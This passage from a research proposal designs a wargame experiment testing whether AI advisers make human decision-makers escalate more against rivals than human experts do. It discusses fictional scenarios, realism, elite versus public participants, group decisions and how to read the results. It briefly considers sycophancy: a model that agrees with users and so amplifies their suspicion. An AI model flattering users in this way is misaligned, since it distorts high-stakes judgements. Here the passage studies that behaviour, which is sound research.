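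Randomly assigning the rival's motives would also prevent advisers from finding the answer by remembering a similar crisis, because the same file would go with an aggressive rival in some games and a defensive one in others. Remembering one could still bias their advice. For example, a file that resembled the summer of 1914 might lead both the model and a human expert to expect a needless spiral.

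Fictional states also put human experts at a disadvantage, because they take away some of what makes those experts useful, such as knowledge of how a particular army trains in winter. An AI that did better in the game might still do worse than a regional specialist at judging a real country. Giving the experts a day to study the fictional states would reduce this disadvantage but not remove it.

Pozniak and Sania warn that developers update models and that test questions can leak into training data. Whoever runs the experiment should therefore keep the cases unpublished until it ends, use one fixed version of the model and run all groups over the same weeks. Even so, the tested model may be out of date by the time the results appear. Repeating a smaller version of the experiment with each important new model would show whether the results still held.

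### Whether a game can reveal anything about leaders

Jacquelyn Schneider told the Hoover Institution that a wargame has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, which she wrote with Erik Lin-Greenberg and Reid Pauly, points out that such games let researchers study events that rarely happen. The proposed game has players and rules, but its consequences are small payments, and its numbered force levels are not very immersive.

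More realism makes a game harder to control. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes the International Crisis War Game, in which expert teams spend three hours on a crisis between fictional countries. Its designers could change one feature of the crisis at a time, but players may be less engaged than in a more realistic game. Players tend to turn realistic settings into caricatures, though.

A game may also produce too much escalation. According to League and Dawson, wargames give players a strong bias towards action. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by Emery that abstract, computer-assisted games lead to more escalation because they hide its human consequences. Such a bias could hide a difference between the six groups, though it would not by itself create one if all the groups shared it. If 95 per cent of players armed whatever the advice, an alarming adviser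 could persuade few others to arm. To avoid this, the researchers could adjust the game in pilot tests until roughly 40 per cent of players without an adviser armed against a defensive rival. Models could play the earliest pilots cheaply, though Chupilkin warns that they cannot replace experiments on people.

It is less clear whether ordinary people can stand in for leaders. Joshua Kertzer compared the responses of political elites and the public in 162 tests and found a significant difference in only 19. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, point out that most of these tests had no clear effect on either group, so a difference was unlikely to appear. In the 28 tests that did affect the public, elites responded differently in 43 per cent. That figure may be too high, because chance helps some of the effects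 on the public reach significance and so exaggerates the gap with elites. But it is high enough to make a study of the public alone unconvincing.

Professionals are difficult to recruit. Rønning (2026), in *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, sought 200 people in leadership roles and got 102 after extending the deadline. Military organisations can provide many more. The Israeli experiments that Schneier describes had 2,015 participants. A practical plan would use members of the public for all six groups and professionals for only the human expert and default model groups. At 578 people per group, the professional study would need 1,156 participants to measure escalation against defensive rivals alone. West Point cadets and the public differed in Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment, which is a good reason to attempt the professional study.

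Leaders usually decide with a group, which may change the effect of advice. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment by Wayne and others in which groups at first judged an adversary more resolved than individuals did, then revised that judgement less in response to new information. An adviser might therefore have less influence on a group. However, a study of teams would need about as many teams as the individual study needs people, far more than the 48 teams in Lamparth and colleagues' wargame.

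### Which results would answer the question

The researchers should state before the experiment which result would count as amplification. The clearest sign would be that participants escalate more against defensive rivals when the default model advises them than when the human expert does. The researchers could use the rate of under-reaction to tell whether the model gives worse advice or only leans towards alarm.

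| Escalation against defensive rivals, default model compared with human expert | Under-reaction to aggressive rivals | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | The same or higher | Amplification, with worse advice overall |
| Higher | Lower | Amplification caused by a lean towards alarm |
| Lower | The same or lower | Dampening, with better advice overall |
| Lower | Higher | Dampening, but a greater risk of deterrence failure |

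Comparing the default model with no adviser could give a different result, so the researchers should report both comparisons.

The players' judgements of their rivals would help to explain the result. If the model increased escalation and also made players more likely to see defensive rivals as aggressive, misreading would be the probable cause. If their judgements did not change, the model might instead have made arming seem safer or more useful. If the agreeing model increased escalation only among players who were already suspicious, the cause would probably be sycophancy. If escalation also rose among trusting players, that would suggest the model itself was biased towards hostile readings.

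It would be harder to show that AI and human advisers have the same effect. With 578 people per group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 percentage points, so the experiment could find no difference and still miss a meaningful rise or fall. Ruling out differences of more than 5 points in either direction would take about 2,470 people per group.
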